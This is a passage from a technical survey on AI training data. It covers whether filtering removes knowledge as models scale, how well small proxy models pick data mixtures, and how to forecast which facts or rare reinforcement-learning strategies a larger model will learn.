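Both methods became more effective as models grew, with no sign of a sudden recovery. This trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford note that models that learn efficiently might pick up a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. If the power law that Gu and colleagues measured holds, a model roughly 55 times as large could still learn a fact that a filter makes 100 times as rare. Even the 1.8-billion-parameter model might be too small to show this effect.

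*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the effect of scale on filtering as an open question. It also notes that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes their results hard to compare.

### What a developer could measure before training

The usual way to choose a data mixture is to train many small models on different mixtures and use the best mixture for the large model. This can work well for average performance. *Olmix* (2026) compared the results of models with 30 million and 1 billion parameters across mixtures and found a rank correlation of 0.896. *Domain2Vec* (2025) found that the ranking of mixtures of two datasets hardly changed between 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

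Other results show where this method fails. According to *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best mixture for a larger model contains more factual knowledge and less math and code. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that very small models become unreliable guides when the goal includes math and coding. A model below the threshold for a dataset would score near zero with or without it, so a developer might wrongly discard the dataset.

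A better test for sudden gains would track skills individually. A developer could estimate how often each fact or skill appears in the corpus, then find the lowest frequency at which models of several sizes learn it. Suppose models with 1 billion parameters learn only facts that appear at least 1,000 times per trillion tokens. With the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, a model with 10 billion parameters should need about 70 appearances per trillion. The larger model should therefore gain the facts that appear between about 70 and 1,000 times per trillion tokens.

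This forecast works only for skills that a developer can recognize and count in the text. It could fail if one skill depends on another, if the larger model trains on a different mixture, or if the power law changes beyond the tested sizes. For reinforcement learning, a developer could sample many attempts from the pretrained model and estimate how often a rare strategy succeeds. If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which might be enough for the model to learn the strategy in a long training run.
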